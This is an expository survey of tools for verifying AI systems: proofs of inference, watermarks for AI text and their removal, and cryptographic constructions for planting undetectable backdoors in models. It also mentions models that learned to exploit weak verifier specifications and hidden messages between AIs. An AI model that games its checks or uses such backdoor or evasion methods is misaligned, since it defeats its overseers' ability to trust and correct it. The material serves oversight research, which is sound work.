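Users of a hosted model can't tell from its replies whether the company ran the model it advertised or a cheaper one. The company could prove that the weights it committed to produced the text, but until recently this looked impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that proving a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. The estimate assumed that each token would take 803 seconds to prove. However, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the 803 seconds cover a pass over 2,048 tokens, and that newer systems prove a whole reply at once.

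Proofs have since become much cheaper to produce. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) produced a proof of correct computation for a 4,096-token sequence from the open model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is 135 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. It uses the Fiat–Shamir method, so its security depends on the random-oracle heuristic.

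Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, hides the weights. It processes about 111 tokens per second on a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, however, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only the token that follows, so proving takes about nine seconds per token checked.

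Both systems also change the model slightly. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose results can depend on the order of additions, so Solberg replaced it with exact integer arithmetic. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The company proves that it ran the integer version, so it has to serve that version to its users.

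*Beyond Training* (September 2026) judged that such proofs were still orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use with frontier models, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them. A fiftyfold cost is too much to pay on every request, but spot checks would be more affordable. If the company first committed to all its replies and then had to prove that it had computed a random 1% of them correctly, its computing bill would rise by 40 to 50%.

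*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that needs less computation. The company commits to all the intermediate values of a computation but reveals only those on a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. But a single check can miss cheating off the path.

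Proofs of training take much longer to produce. Xia and colleagues report that one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes about a thousand times as long to prove as to run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) skips the training steps and proves how well the finished weights perform on inputs that the auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, the operations it covers took 131 seconds to prove. An auditor could use this to check what a model can do, but not what data the company trained it on.

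### Computations that ask people questions

In the sum-check protocol, the overseer must evaluate the polynomial at points such as x = 7. This is impossible if some steps of the computation are human judgements. A person can say whether a clause in a contract is fair, but not what the verdict would be if the answer to an earlier yes-or-no question were 7. The proof of IP = PSPACE therefore fails when the computation can query a human-judgement oracle, although the PSPACE theorem for debate still holds.

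No protocol can fully avoid this. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that interactive proofs with a single prover cannot handle all computations of this kind. If the outcome depends on a long list of unpredictable judgements all being right, the overseer has to check every one. Chen and colleagues therefore add a condition on either the computation or the oracle.

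The computation must be ε-robust, meaning that changing a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the outcome. Suppose Alice reviews an enormous contract by predicting thousands of human judgements, and errors in 1% of them would not change the verdict. She writes down all the questions and answers, sends the overseer a hash of the list, and then uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the verdict follows from the list. The overseer picks 2/ε questions at random, in this case 200, and asks people to answer them.

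If at most 1% of Alice's answers are wrong, the verdict is still right. If more than 1% are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks pass is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and the overseer can lower this by repeating the protocol. The number of questions is the same whether the contract needs ten thousand judgements or ten million.

This version needs collision-resistant hashing. Chen and colleagues also give a version that needs no hardness assumption, but it requires more human answers and more computing time for the overseer. If the questions come in d stages, with later ones depending on earlier answers, people have to answer on the order of σd/ε questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The overseer's computing time includes a term proportional to εℓ, where ℓ is the total number of judgements, so it grows with the size of the task.

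The alternative condition is that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The overseer needs to query it only once, at a random point, though the security proof assumes that a certain lattice problem is hard. People's judgements are not known to have this form. Anyone can turn a database into such a polynomial, though, so the protocol might let an AI prove claims about the contents of the web. However, the overseer would need a trustworthy source for the polynomial's value at a point that corresponds to no actual entry.

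Compared with debate, the overseer loses the ability to check fragile arguments, which a single mistake can ruin. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can point to the one wrong step in a million, and a constant number of human judgements settles the dispute. Without Bob, a fragile argument has no useful robustness, and the overseer would need at least as many human judgements as the argument contains. But nobody has to train an honest opponent as capable as Alice, and Alice has no one to collude with. Both approaches require instructions for doing the task, and Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when the overseer has none.

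Audits are often robust because they concern averages. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) considers claims such as "80% of the model's answers are acceptable". To estimate such a rate to within g, an auditor working alone must grade on the order of 1/g² answers, or 2,500 for two percentage points. In the paper's protocols, the company does that grading and the auditor regrades only about 1/g answers, or 50, up to a constant factor.

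About fifty can be enough because a company that overstates the rate by two points must misreport at least 2% of the grades. Regrading 150 answers at random would catch this 95% of the time. The protocols need no cryptography, but the company has to commit to a model before it learns the test inputs. If the inputs come from real users, the auditor still has to collect all 2,500.

Couteau and colleagues also allow for graders who disagree, as people often do about safety, provided that g is more than twice the average disagreement. This is a demanding condition, because if the company's graders and the auditor's differ on 5% of answers, the auditor can't use the protocol to detect an overstatement of ten points or less.

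### Models that prove their own answers

An overseer can also train an AI to prove its answers. Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving if, on most inputs from some distribution, it gives an answer and convinces a fixed verification algorithm that the answer is right. The model may fail to prove some correct answers, but on every input the verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability.

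They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, a model outputs the numbers −1 and 3, because

84 · (−1) + 30 · 3 = 6

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so none can be larger than 6.

A small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, trained only to give answers, was right 99.8% of the time on numbers up to 10,000. When Amit and colleagues trained it on examples with proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded proofs the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3%, but took millions of training iterations. Training on examples that included the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm worked best. After 100,000 iterations, the model proved 96.0% of its answers.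 An overseer who accepted only proved answers would reject more than a third of the correct answers from the model that proved 60.3%.

Researchers now apply similar training to software. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained models to write code that a program verifier accepts and raised their success rate on the DafnyBench benchmark from 66.1% to 93.5%.

Few questions outside mathematics and programming have a verification algorithm, so *Trust but Verify* (2026) used an ordinary language model as the verifier for expert questions in many fields. This loses the formal guarantee, because no theorem limits how often a language model accepts a false claim. Only experiments can show whether its verdicts separate reliable from unreliable answers.

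Even a perfect verifier checks only the conditions in its specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that models' rate of verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1% during training, partly because the models learned to exploit weak specifications by writing programs that met the formal conditions but did not do the intended job. With the weak specifications removed, training raised the rate only from 9.7% to 31.1%. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* uses a separate integrity audit, which can overrule the verifier, to guard against cheating.

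Alice could prove that her program follows the pump's safety rule, but the pump could still give a child an overdose if the doctors who wrote the rule forgot about children. Proofs of inference have the same limitation. They can show that a reply came from the model the company committed to, but they would be just as valid if someone had planted a backdoor in that model before the commitment.

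## Watermarks in AI output

A proof of inference helps a customer who can ask the company for one. A teacher who suspects that an AI wrote a student's essay has only the essay to go on. A watermark is a hidden signal that a company puts into everything its model writes, so that anyone with the right key can recognise the text later without knowing the prompt. (The word can also mean a mark in the model itself, usually a backdoor that proves who owns it. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, study how such marks trade off against defences.)

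The company picks a secret key at random, and a modified version of the model uses the key as it writes. A detector then takes a text and the key and answers yes or no. An ideal scheme would meet three demands:

- Nobody without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original.
- The detector almost never flags a text whose author did not use the key.
- The signal survives edits.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, made the first two demands precise. Let D be any efficient program that can send prompts to two models and choose each prompt in the light of earlier replies. The watermark is undetectable if for every such D and every constant c

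| Pr[D(Model, Model) = 1] − Pr[D(Model, Watermarked) = 1] | < 1/λᶜ

for all large λ, where λ is the length of the key. For the second demand, the chance that a random key makes the detector flag any given text must be just as small. This matters because programs that guess from style alone whether an AI wrote something have already led to false accusations against students, and they wrongly flag non-native English writers more often.

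The first demand guarantees quality, though it may look excessive because few readers would mind if some words became slightly more common. If the watermark made the model's code buggier or its prose clumsier by any measure that an efficient program can compute, that program could tell the watermarked model from the original. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, concede that a watermark may not need to be this well hidden, but argue that no weaker guarantee covers every use people make of the text. If one-way functions exist, a watermark can avoid any loss of quality that an efficient program could measure, so Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026) is too pessimistic, at least about such losses, when it doubts that any watermark can leave prose quality intact.

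### One random number per bit

The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir is easiest to explain for a model that writes in bits. Any model's tokens can be encoded this way, and seventeen bits are enough for each of GPT-4's roughly 100,000 tokens. At each step, the model calculates a probability p that the next bit is 1. It can then draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and write 1 if u ≤ p. The watermarked model instead takes u from a secret list of random numbers that the detector also has. To a user who doesn't know the list, a single reply looks exactly like one the original model might have written.

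The detector gives the j-th bit a score of

ln(1/uⱼ) if the bit is 1, and ln(1/(1 − uⱼ)) if it is 0.

In a text that has nothing to do with the list, the scores average 1 per bit. In a watermarked text, the ones tend to fall where u is small and the zeros where u is large, and both raise the score. The average becomes

1 + H(p) · ln 2

where H(p) is the entropy of the bit, which is 1 if the model was tossing a fair coin and 0 if it had no doubt what to write. The detector never has to know p, so it doesn't need the prompt or the model.

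Real text is much more predictable than coin tosses, with an entropy of only about one bit per word according to *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025). If each word is one token, a watermarked reply of 1,000 tokens is 17,000 bits long and should score about 693 points more than an ordinary text of the same length. The scores of ordinary texts have a standard deviation of about 130 points, so the signal is clear. However, the security proof uses a much stricter threshold, requiring the score to exceed the average by λ√L for a text of L bits. With a 128-bit key (λ = 128), a watermarked text would need about 580,000 tokens to reach that threshold. A company would presumably choose a lower one and accept more false alarms.

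The secret list is good for only one reply. If the model used it again, it would answer the same prompt with exactly the same words. Christ, Gunn and Zamir therefore replace the list with a pseudorandom function F, which has a secret key k, and set

uⱼ = Fₖ(r, j)

where r is a label that differs from reply to reply. The detector needs r too, but the model can't simply print it in the text. Their solution is to use the opening of the reply as the label:

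1. The model writes the opening with truly random numbers. For each bit it adds −log₂ of the probability with which it chose that bit. The total, called the empirical entropy, is roughly the number of coin tosses needed to produce the opening.
2. When the total reaches λ, everything written so far becomes r.
3. The model writes the rest of the reply with the numbers Fₖ(r, j).
4. The detector tries every possible opening of a text as r, and checks whether the remainder scores unusually high.

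With a 128-bit key and one bit of entropy per token, roughly the first 128 tokens carry no watermark. After that many tokens, two replies are extremely unlikely to share an opening, even if a user keeps sending the same prompt. The pseudorandom function F therefore almost never receives the same input twice, and its values look like fresh random numbers. Anyone who could detect the watermark without the key could also tell F from a truly random function. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, so the scheme requires only that one-way functions exist. In a second version, the model chooses a new r each time it has accumulated enough fresh entropy, so the detector can work from an excerpt.

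If a prompt has one correct answer and the model always gives it, an undetectable scheme can't mark the reply, because any change would be noticeable. More generally, if a scheme marks replies with an empirical entropy of up to t bits, an observer can detect it with a number of queries exponential in t. High average entropy isn't enough to avoid this problem. A model might give the same one-word reply 99% of the time and otherwise print a long random string. Lengthening the string can raise the average entropy without limit, but an undetectable scheme could still mark only about 1% of the replies.

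### Undetectable watermarks need one-way functions

An observer with unlimited time can always find a watermark like this by trying every key. Take a detector with a 128-bit key that flags one ordinary text in 1,000, whichever key is in use, and give it 20 independent ordinary texts. The chance that one particular key flags all 20 is (1/1,000)²⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, so the chance that any key at all flags all 20 is at most

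2¹²⁸ × 10⁻⁶⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²²

If the 20 texts come from the watermarked model, some key does flag them all, namely the real one, provided the detector misses nothing. Even if it misses one watermarked text in 100, the real key flags all 20 with probability 82%. Twenty watermarked texts and 20 ordinary ones are therefore statistically very far apart. (If only the average false-alarm rate over all keys is low, most keys still have a low rate, and the argument can leave out the others.)

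Christ, Gunn and Zamir use this kind of argument to prove that a watermark can be undetectable only to observers with limited computing power. Goldreich's theorem about indistinguishable sources also applies to watermarks. One source can be an efficient program that produces 20 ordinary texts, and the other an efficient program that picks a random key and produces 20 texts watermarked with it. If the two sources are statistically far apart but no efficient test can distinguish them, one-way functions exist.

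Undetectable watermarks with a short, reusable key exist exactly when one-way functions do. A company could therefore use them in Minicrypt and Cryptomania, but not in Algorithmica, Heuristica or Pessiland. The same theory determines whether an overseer could detect hidden messages between AIs that share a key.

### What a company could still do without one-way functions

The counting argument needs about one text for every ten bits of key, so it fails if the key is long enough. Christ, Gunn and Zamir point out that a company could go back to the secret list of random numbers and use each number only once. The watermarked text would then have exactly the same distribution as ordinary text, and no amount of computing would reveal the mark without the key. But a 1,000-token reply would use up 17,000 numbers. At four bytes per number, a billion such replies would use up 68 terabytes of key,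 and the detector would have to compare a suspicious essay with every part of it.

The company could save space by reusing parts of the key. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues proposed a robust watermark that does not distort the distribution of the text in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Christ and Gunn explain that this guarantee covers only a single reply. If every reply uses the same seed, they all lean towards the same first word, the same second word and so on. Choosing at random from a stock of seeds makes the repetition less frequent, but the detector has to try every seed. With a million seeds, two replies will probably share a seed within the first 1,200 or so, and a persistent user could notice.

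Another option is to accept a watermark that detectably changes the text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that selects a random set of "green" tokens before each word and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from it. The detector counts green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens will contain about 100, give or take 7. A count of 140 would arise by chance in fewer than one text in 100 million.

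This changes how often the model uses each word in a given context, so an efficient test can detect it in any world. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) classes this scheme and that of Kuditipudi and colleagues as detectable, along with an early proposal by Scott Aaronson. A detectable watermark can still be useful, because most readers won't run the test. Without one-way functions, however, someone who had collected enough marked texts could work out a key that explains them and put the company's watermark on their own texts.

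Visible watermarks may also be enough for measuring how much AI text is in circulation. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes signals too weak to identify any single text but strong enough to estimate the share of watermarked texts in a large collection. For example, a watermark might raise the proportion of green tokens from 50% to 51%. A text of 200 tokens would then contain two extra green tokens on average, too few to distinguish from chance. In a collection of 10,000 texts of this length, the proportion of green tokens could be used to estimate the share written by AI, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. This would not help the teacher, but it would protect people from having their AI use exposed.

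### Codes that survive edits

The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir tolerates cutting but not scattered changes. Changing a single word in the part of the text that serves as the label r makes the detector calculate completely different numbers for what follows, so detection requires a long enough stretch of unaltered text.

Christ and Gunn solved this with pseudorandom codes. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some symbols arrive wrong. A pseudorandom code also makes its codewords look random to anyone without the key. These goals conflict because redundancy creates patterns that a random string lacks.

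For each reply, the watermarked model encodes the message "this is watermarked" as a new codeword, which it uses in place of its random bits. Each bit of the text is more likely than not to match the corresponding bit of the codeword, so the text is a noisy copy of the codeword, and edits add more noise. The detector feeds the text to the decoder. Because every reply uses a new codeword, there is no repetition for a user to notice.

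In Christ and Gunn's code, the redundancy consists of secret parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions where the codeword, before any noise, always has an even number of ones. In a random string, a check holds half the time. If noise flips 10% of the bits, a check on ten positions still holds about 55.4% of the time, so out of 10,000 checks about 5,540 will hold instead of 5,000, an excess of more than ten standard deviations. The checks have to be small because with 30 positions per check, the rate drops to 50.06%, almost the same as for a random string.

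The codewords look random if learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. The problem is to recover a secret string of n bits from equations, each stating whether a random selection of the bits has an odd or even sum. A fixed share of the equations, such as one in ten, is wrong. Without the errors, anyone could recover the secret by linear algebra, but with them nobody knows an efficient method. Christ and Gunn need one of two assumptions. Either LPN must resist even algorithms that take 2^O(√n) steps, or both LPN and the planted XOR problem must resist polynomial-time algorithms. The planted XOR problem is to detect whether someone has planted a small set of bit strings that cancel out in an otherwise random collection.

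Either assumption implies that we live in Cryptomania. Christ and Gunn's code also has a public-key version, in which anyone can produce codewords but only the holder of the secret key can recognise them. This gives public-key encryption, because anyone could send the key holder encrypted bits by using a codeword for 1 and a random string for 0.

Small checks are also easier to find. Christ, Golowich and colleagues note that in the most robust image watermark built this way, each check covers three positions. A string of 10,000 bits has only about 170 billion sets of three, so someone with enough marked images could test them all. Larger checks are safer, but in a string of n bits their size can grow only as fast as log n, and an observer can always search through them in about n^log n steps. That number grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers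 want an attack to take. All pseudorandom codes proposed before December 2025 had this weakness.

### Can one-way functions give robustness too?

A watermark built from a pseudorandom function can survive edits if they are rare. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (Garg, Gunn and Wang, 2025) describes a simple code due to Ghentiyala and Guruswami. Each of its many blocks contains a random string r followed by Fₖ(r), where F is a pseudorandom function with key k. The detector looks for an intact block. If each half of a block has 40 bits and noise flips 1% of the bits, about 45% of the blocks survive. At 10%, only about one in 4,600 does. Longer blocks would survive even less often, but shorter ones would soon repeat the same r, which an observer could notice. The method works if the error rate shrinks towards zero as the key grows, but not if it stays constant.

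Garg and colleagues prove that no construction of the usual kind can do better. Their proof gives the encoder and decoder a random oracle, a truly random function that both can query. The oracle helps only if both make the same query, and the decoder must work out its query from a corrupted codeword. Some queries are common whatever the codeword, and the encoder and decoder could store the answers to those in their key instead. The others depend on the details of the codeword, and random errors almost always change them. The oracle therefore adds nothing, and the encoder and decoder are left with only their key, which an observer with unlimited time can defeat by trying every key.

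The result extends from random oracles to nearly all general-purpose cryptographic tools, including public-key encryption and an idealised form of obfuscation. Döttling, Müller and Rajasree (2025), in *Separating Pseudorandom Codes from Local Oracles*, independently proved a similar barrier for codes made of bits. They also showed that the barrier can be avoided if each symbol comes from a large alphabet, because one-way functions are then enough to build codes that tolerate high error rates. But watermarks based on large alphabets need a lot of entropy in each word, and real text has about one bit.

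Both papers rule out only constructions that use an arbitrary one-way function as a black box. They do not show that robust undetectable watermarks are impossible in Minicrypt, because a construction could still exploit the structure of a particular problem, as Christ and Gunn's does with LPN.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) proves that Christ and Gunn's codes withstand errors chosen by someone who has already seen other codewords. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) handles inserted and deleted symbols as well as replaced ones, assuming it is hard to learn a parity of about log n hidden bits from noisy examples. But its code uses a large alphabet, so the watermark needs unrealistically unpredictable text.

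Christ, Golowich and colleagues overcome both this problem and the n^log n attacks, but they need a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture. They start with random codewords from a standard error-correcting code, such as a Reed–Solomon code, in which each codeword lists the values of a low-degree polynomial at different points. Then they shuffle the positions, relabel the symbols at each position with a secret substitution, and replace a constant fraction of the symbols with random ones. The conjecture is that no efficient program can distinguish the results from random strings, even given many of them. The detector knows the shuffle and the substitutions, so it can undo them and decode as usual.

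Some evidence supports the conjecture. For small alphabets, Christ, Golowich and colleagues prove that a few codewords, up to a number proportional to log n, look almost perfectly random even to an observer with unlimited time. The conjecture also follows from an older one that cryptographers proposed for private database searches. But both conjectures are recent, and leaving out the shuffle, the substitutions or the noise makes them false for some codes. Basing equally strong security on LPN or learning with errors is still an open problem. The new codes have no known public-key version, so as far as anyone knows the conjecture could hold in Minicrypt.

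This watermark works for text with any constant entropy α per token, and tolerates edits to a constant fraction of the text. That fraction shrinks roughly as α⁷, so halving the entropy makes the guaranteed tolerance about 128 times smaller. The guarantee holds even if the editor has unlimited computing power and knows the detection key. This partly answers another objection from Daring Fireball, that only Anthropic and Google can check for the watermarks in text from Claude and Gemini, while a useful watermark would be one anyone can check. A company could publish the detection key for such a watermark without making it easier to remove with a few edits. The watermark would no longer be undetectable, but the text would be as good as before for any purpose that doesn't involve the key.

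### A limit that holds in every world

All these guarantees cover only a limited number of edits. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls such watermarks weak. A strong watermark is one that no efficient attacker can remove without making the text noticeably worse. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original did. The second is that there are many good answers and that small changes connect them, so an attacker can get from any good answer to a fair sample of the others.

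The theorem covers every watermarking scheme, whether or not the key is secret, and the attacker can be weaker than the model that wrote the text. It is this general because the attacker does not have to preserve the text's meaning. A student who wants to cheat can use any essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes a different argument from the watermarked one.

Neither assumption is cryptographic, so no hardness result would protect a watermark against such an attacker, and the limit applies in Cryptomania as much as in Algorithmica. The second assumption is also hard for a defender to avoid. The Kempner Institute's *Watermarking in the Sand* acknowledges that some prompts have only one good answer, but notes that watermarks, like the attack, need many good answers. A detector with few false alarms must leave most of the possible good answers unflagged.

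Zhang and colleagues supported the theorem with an experiment on three text watermarks. They lowered the average detection scores for all three below the usual threshold, and their judge, GPT-4, only slightly preferred the original texts.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, replied that real attackers do not meet the theorem's conditions. If small changes led to a fair sample of all good answers, an altered text should keep no trace of the original. But language models given 4,555 altered texts, each with two possible originals, identified the right one every time, even after hundreds of edits. The judges of quality were also unreliable. The best one scored 77.4% on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, against human verdicts. Attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average, but only 10.5% of the time when success also required people to confirm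 that the quality was intact.

The evidence on quality is the more important part of this reply. The first result shows only that the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, since a text can lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin. The second result, on quality, depends on how good the judges were in 2025. Zhang and colleagues predicted that both assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved, and it would be surprising if judging essay quality were an exception. Harel-Canada and colleagues, however, think their result counts against the widespread belief that verification is easier than generation. If that belief is right, overseers can check an AI's work more easily, but attackers can also remove watermarks more easily.

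A narrower limit applies even without these assumptions. Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that if a watermark is undetectable, a user with a certain kind of access to the model can always get text without it. They estimated that an 8,000-token text would cost about $960 this way at 2023 prices, compared with 48 cents normally. Anyone who has an equally good model without a watermark can use that instead. Watermarks are therefore better at catching people who make little effort to hide their use of AI than people determined to hide it.

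### Signed provenance records

A company can attach a digitally signed record to the content instead of hiding a signal in it. The record contains a hash of the file and details such as which model made the file and when. Content Credentials, a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA, works this way for images, video and other files.

Digital signatures exist exactly when one-way functions do, so a signed record would be secure in Minicrypt, but anyone could forge one in Algorithmica, Heuristica or Pessiland. Unlike a watermark, a signed record doesn't require entropy in the content, so a company can sign a one-word answer. The reader needs a trustworthy way to find out which key to check the signature against.

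Signed records and watermarks fail in opposite ways. A record no longer matches its file if a single character changes, and it is lost when someone copies the text into an email, so a missing record is no evidence that a person made something. Signed records are more useful to people who want to prove where something came from, such as a news agency that signs its photographs.

A robust watermark may survive changes that it shouldn't. If someone inserts "not" into a sentence of medical advice, the detector will still attribute the text to the company's model. Christ and Gunn therefore treat unforgeable attribution as a separate goal from detection. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) aims for such attribution by using signatures that tolerate small changes. A watermark that contains a signature has to encode a message, not just show that the text is watermarked.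 *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) gives codes in which nearly half the bits can carry a message.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, so that they can be detected as artificial. The marking must be robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and the Act's preamble mentions watermarks, metadata and cryptographic methods among the possible techniques. The article applies from 2 August 2026, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give systems already on the market more time.

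California's AI Transparency Act also applies from 2 August 2026, after lawmakers postponed it from January. Providers with more than a million monthly users must put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and offer a free tool for detecting them. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data they find in content. The Act does not cover text, which is the hardest medium to mark because each word has so little entropy.

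## Detecting backdoors in a model

A model with a backdoor behaves normally on almost every input, but someone with a secret key can alter an ordinary input to change the model's answer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but the company could still sell applicants a service that tells them how to adjust the last few digits of the amount they ask for so that the classifier approves the loan.

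Formally, a backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. The first replaces the honest training algorithm and outputs a classifier and a key. The second takes the key and an input x, and outputs a nearby input x′ for which the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the first algorithm's classifiers from honestly trained ones.

A backdoor can be undetectable in two senses, depending on what the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs to the classifier and look at its answers. With white-box access, the tester also gets the classifier's complete description, including all its weights. A backdoor that is white-box undetectable is therefore also black-box undetectable, but the reverse is not always true.

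Both definitions depend on what honest training produces. No efficient test can determine whether the line in the pump program that uses the pseudorandom generator hides a trigger. But if honest programmers never write such a line, an overseer can reject every program that contains it.

### Hiding a backdoor from black-box tests

If one-way functions exist, every training algorithm has a black-box undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this using digital signatures, which exist exactly when one-way functions do. Every input that triggers the backdoor contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. A tester without the key will almost certainly never send such an input, however cleverly they choose their inputs, so they will see only normal behaviour.

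Even a tester who reads the weights can't find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. But the tester may notice that the classifier checks signatures, which serves no purpose in a loan model. The triggers are non-replicable, meaning someone who has seen many of them still can't make a new one.

In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, no amount of behavioural testing can rule out a backdoor, so the overseer has to look inside the model or find out how it was made.

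### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

The white-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues cover only two training methods. The first, random Fourier features, fills the first layer of a network with fixed random numbers and trains only a linear layer on top. The second uses a single hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. In both cases the malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

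For random Fourier features, the tampering is undetectable if a continuous form of learning with errors is hard. In this problem, one receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random Gaussian vector. Either z is a random number between 0 and 1, or

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, ⟨y, s⟩ is the inner product, γ is a fixed scale and e is a small random error. The task is to say which. An efficient method would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even in the worst case.

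The theorem for random ReLU networks assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether points come from a standard Gaussian distribution or from one that varies slightly more in a secret direction involving only a few coordinates. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem, which is to detect a group of mutual friends added to an otherwise random social network.

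A proof that the company ran the right training algorithm on the right data would not expose either backdoor. The bank would also need assurance about the random numbers used in training. The bank could supply these or generate them jointly with the company, but this only helps if the bank can specify the whole training procedure, which a customer paying for the company's expertise usually can't do.

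These backdoors have weaknesses that the signature-based ones lack. The random Fourier features backdoor adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can trigger the backdoor on others. A more basic problem is that, even without the key, one can efficiently find adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that change the model's answer) for this construction that are stronger than those the key provides. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report this in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, having learned of it from Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The key therefore gives its owner no real advantage, even though no efficient test can detect the tampering.

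### Certifying that a model is robust

Suppose a training algorithm produces only perfectly robust classifiers, which have no adversarial examples. If this algorithm has a white-box undetectable backdoor, there are also classifiers that have an adversarial example for every input, and no efficient test can distinguish them from the robust ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

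An efficient certifier that never approves a backdoored classifier would have to reject nearly all the robust classifiers that the same training algorithm produces. The overseer could switch to a training algorithm whose classifiers are easier to certify, or ask the trainer for more evidence, such as a proof of how it chose its random numbers. This resembles Christiano's advice to reject any program that isn't obviously safe, and it likewise means rejecting some programs that are safe.

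### Obfuscated models and pre-trained models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to any method of training neural networks, provided honest companies obfuscate their models before release. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the backdoor can be white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The paper also describes a version for language models that relies on steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text.

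The condition on honest companies matters a great deal. Companies have reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But the known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use, and an overseer with enough authority could refuse obfuscated models.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies models closer to those that people use. It proves a white-box theorem for pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. In tests on nine combinations of model and dataset, three published detectors had a mean distinguishing advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the triggers worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time.

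The theorem compares backdoored models with clean models whose weights contain added random noise. It does not show that a backdoored model looks like the original without the noise, so a buyer with a trusted copy of the original could notice the difference. The backdoored models were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and a careful buyer might well notice a loss near 8.5 points. The image classifiers tested are tiny compared with current language models, so little can be inferred from the 0.12 about how well a detector would do on language models.

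### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

An overseer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a trigger when someone uses it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models are functions from n-bit inputs to 0 or 1, all from a class F that both players know.

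1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the wrong answer on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and has to say which case it is.

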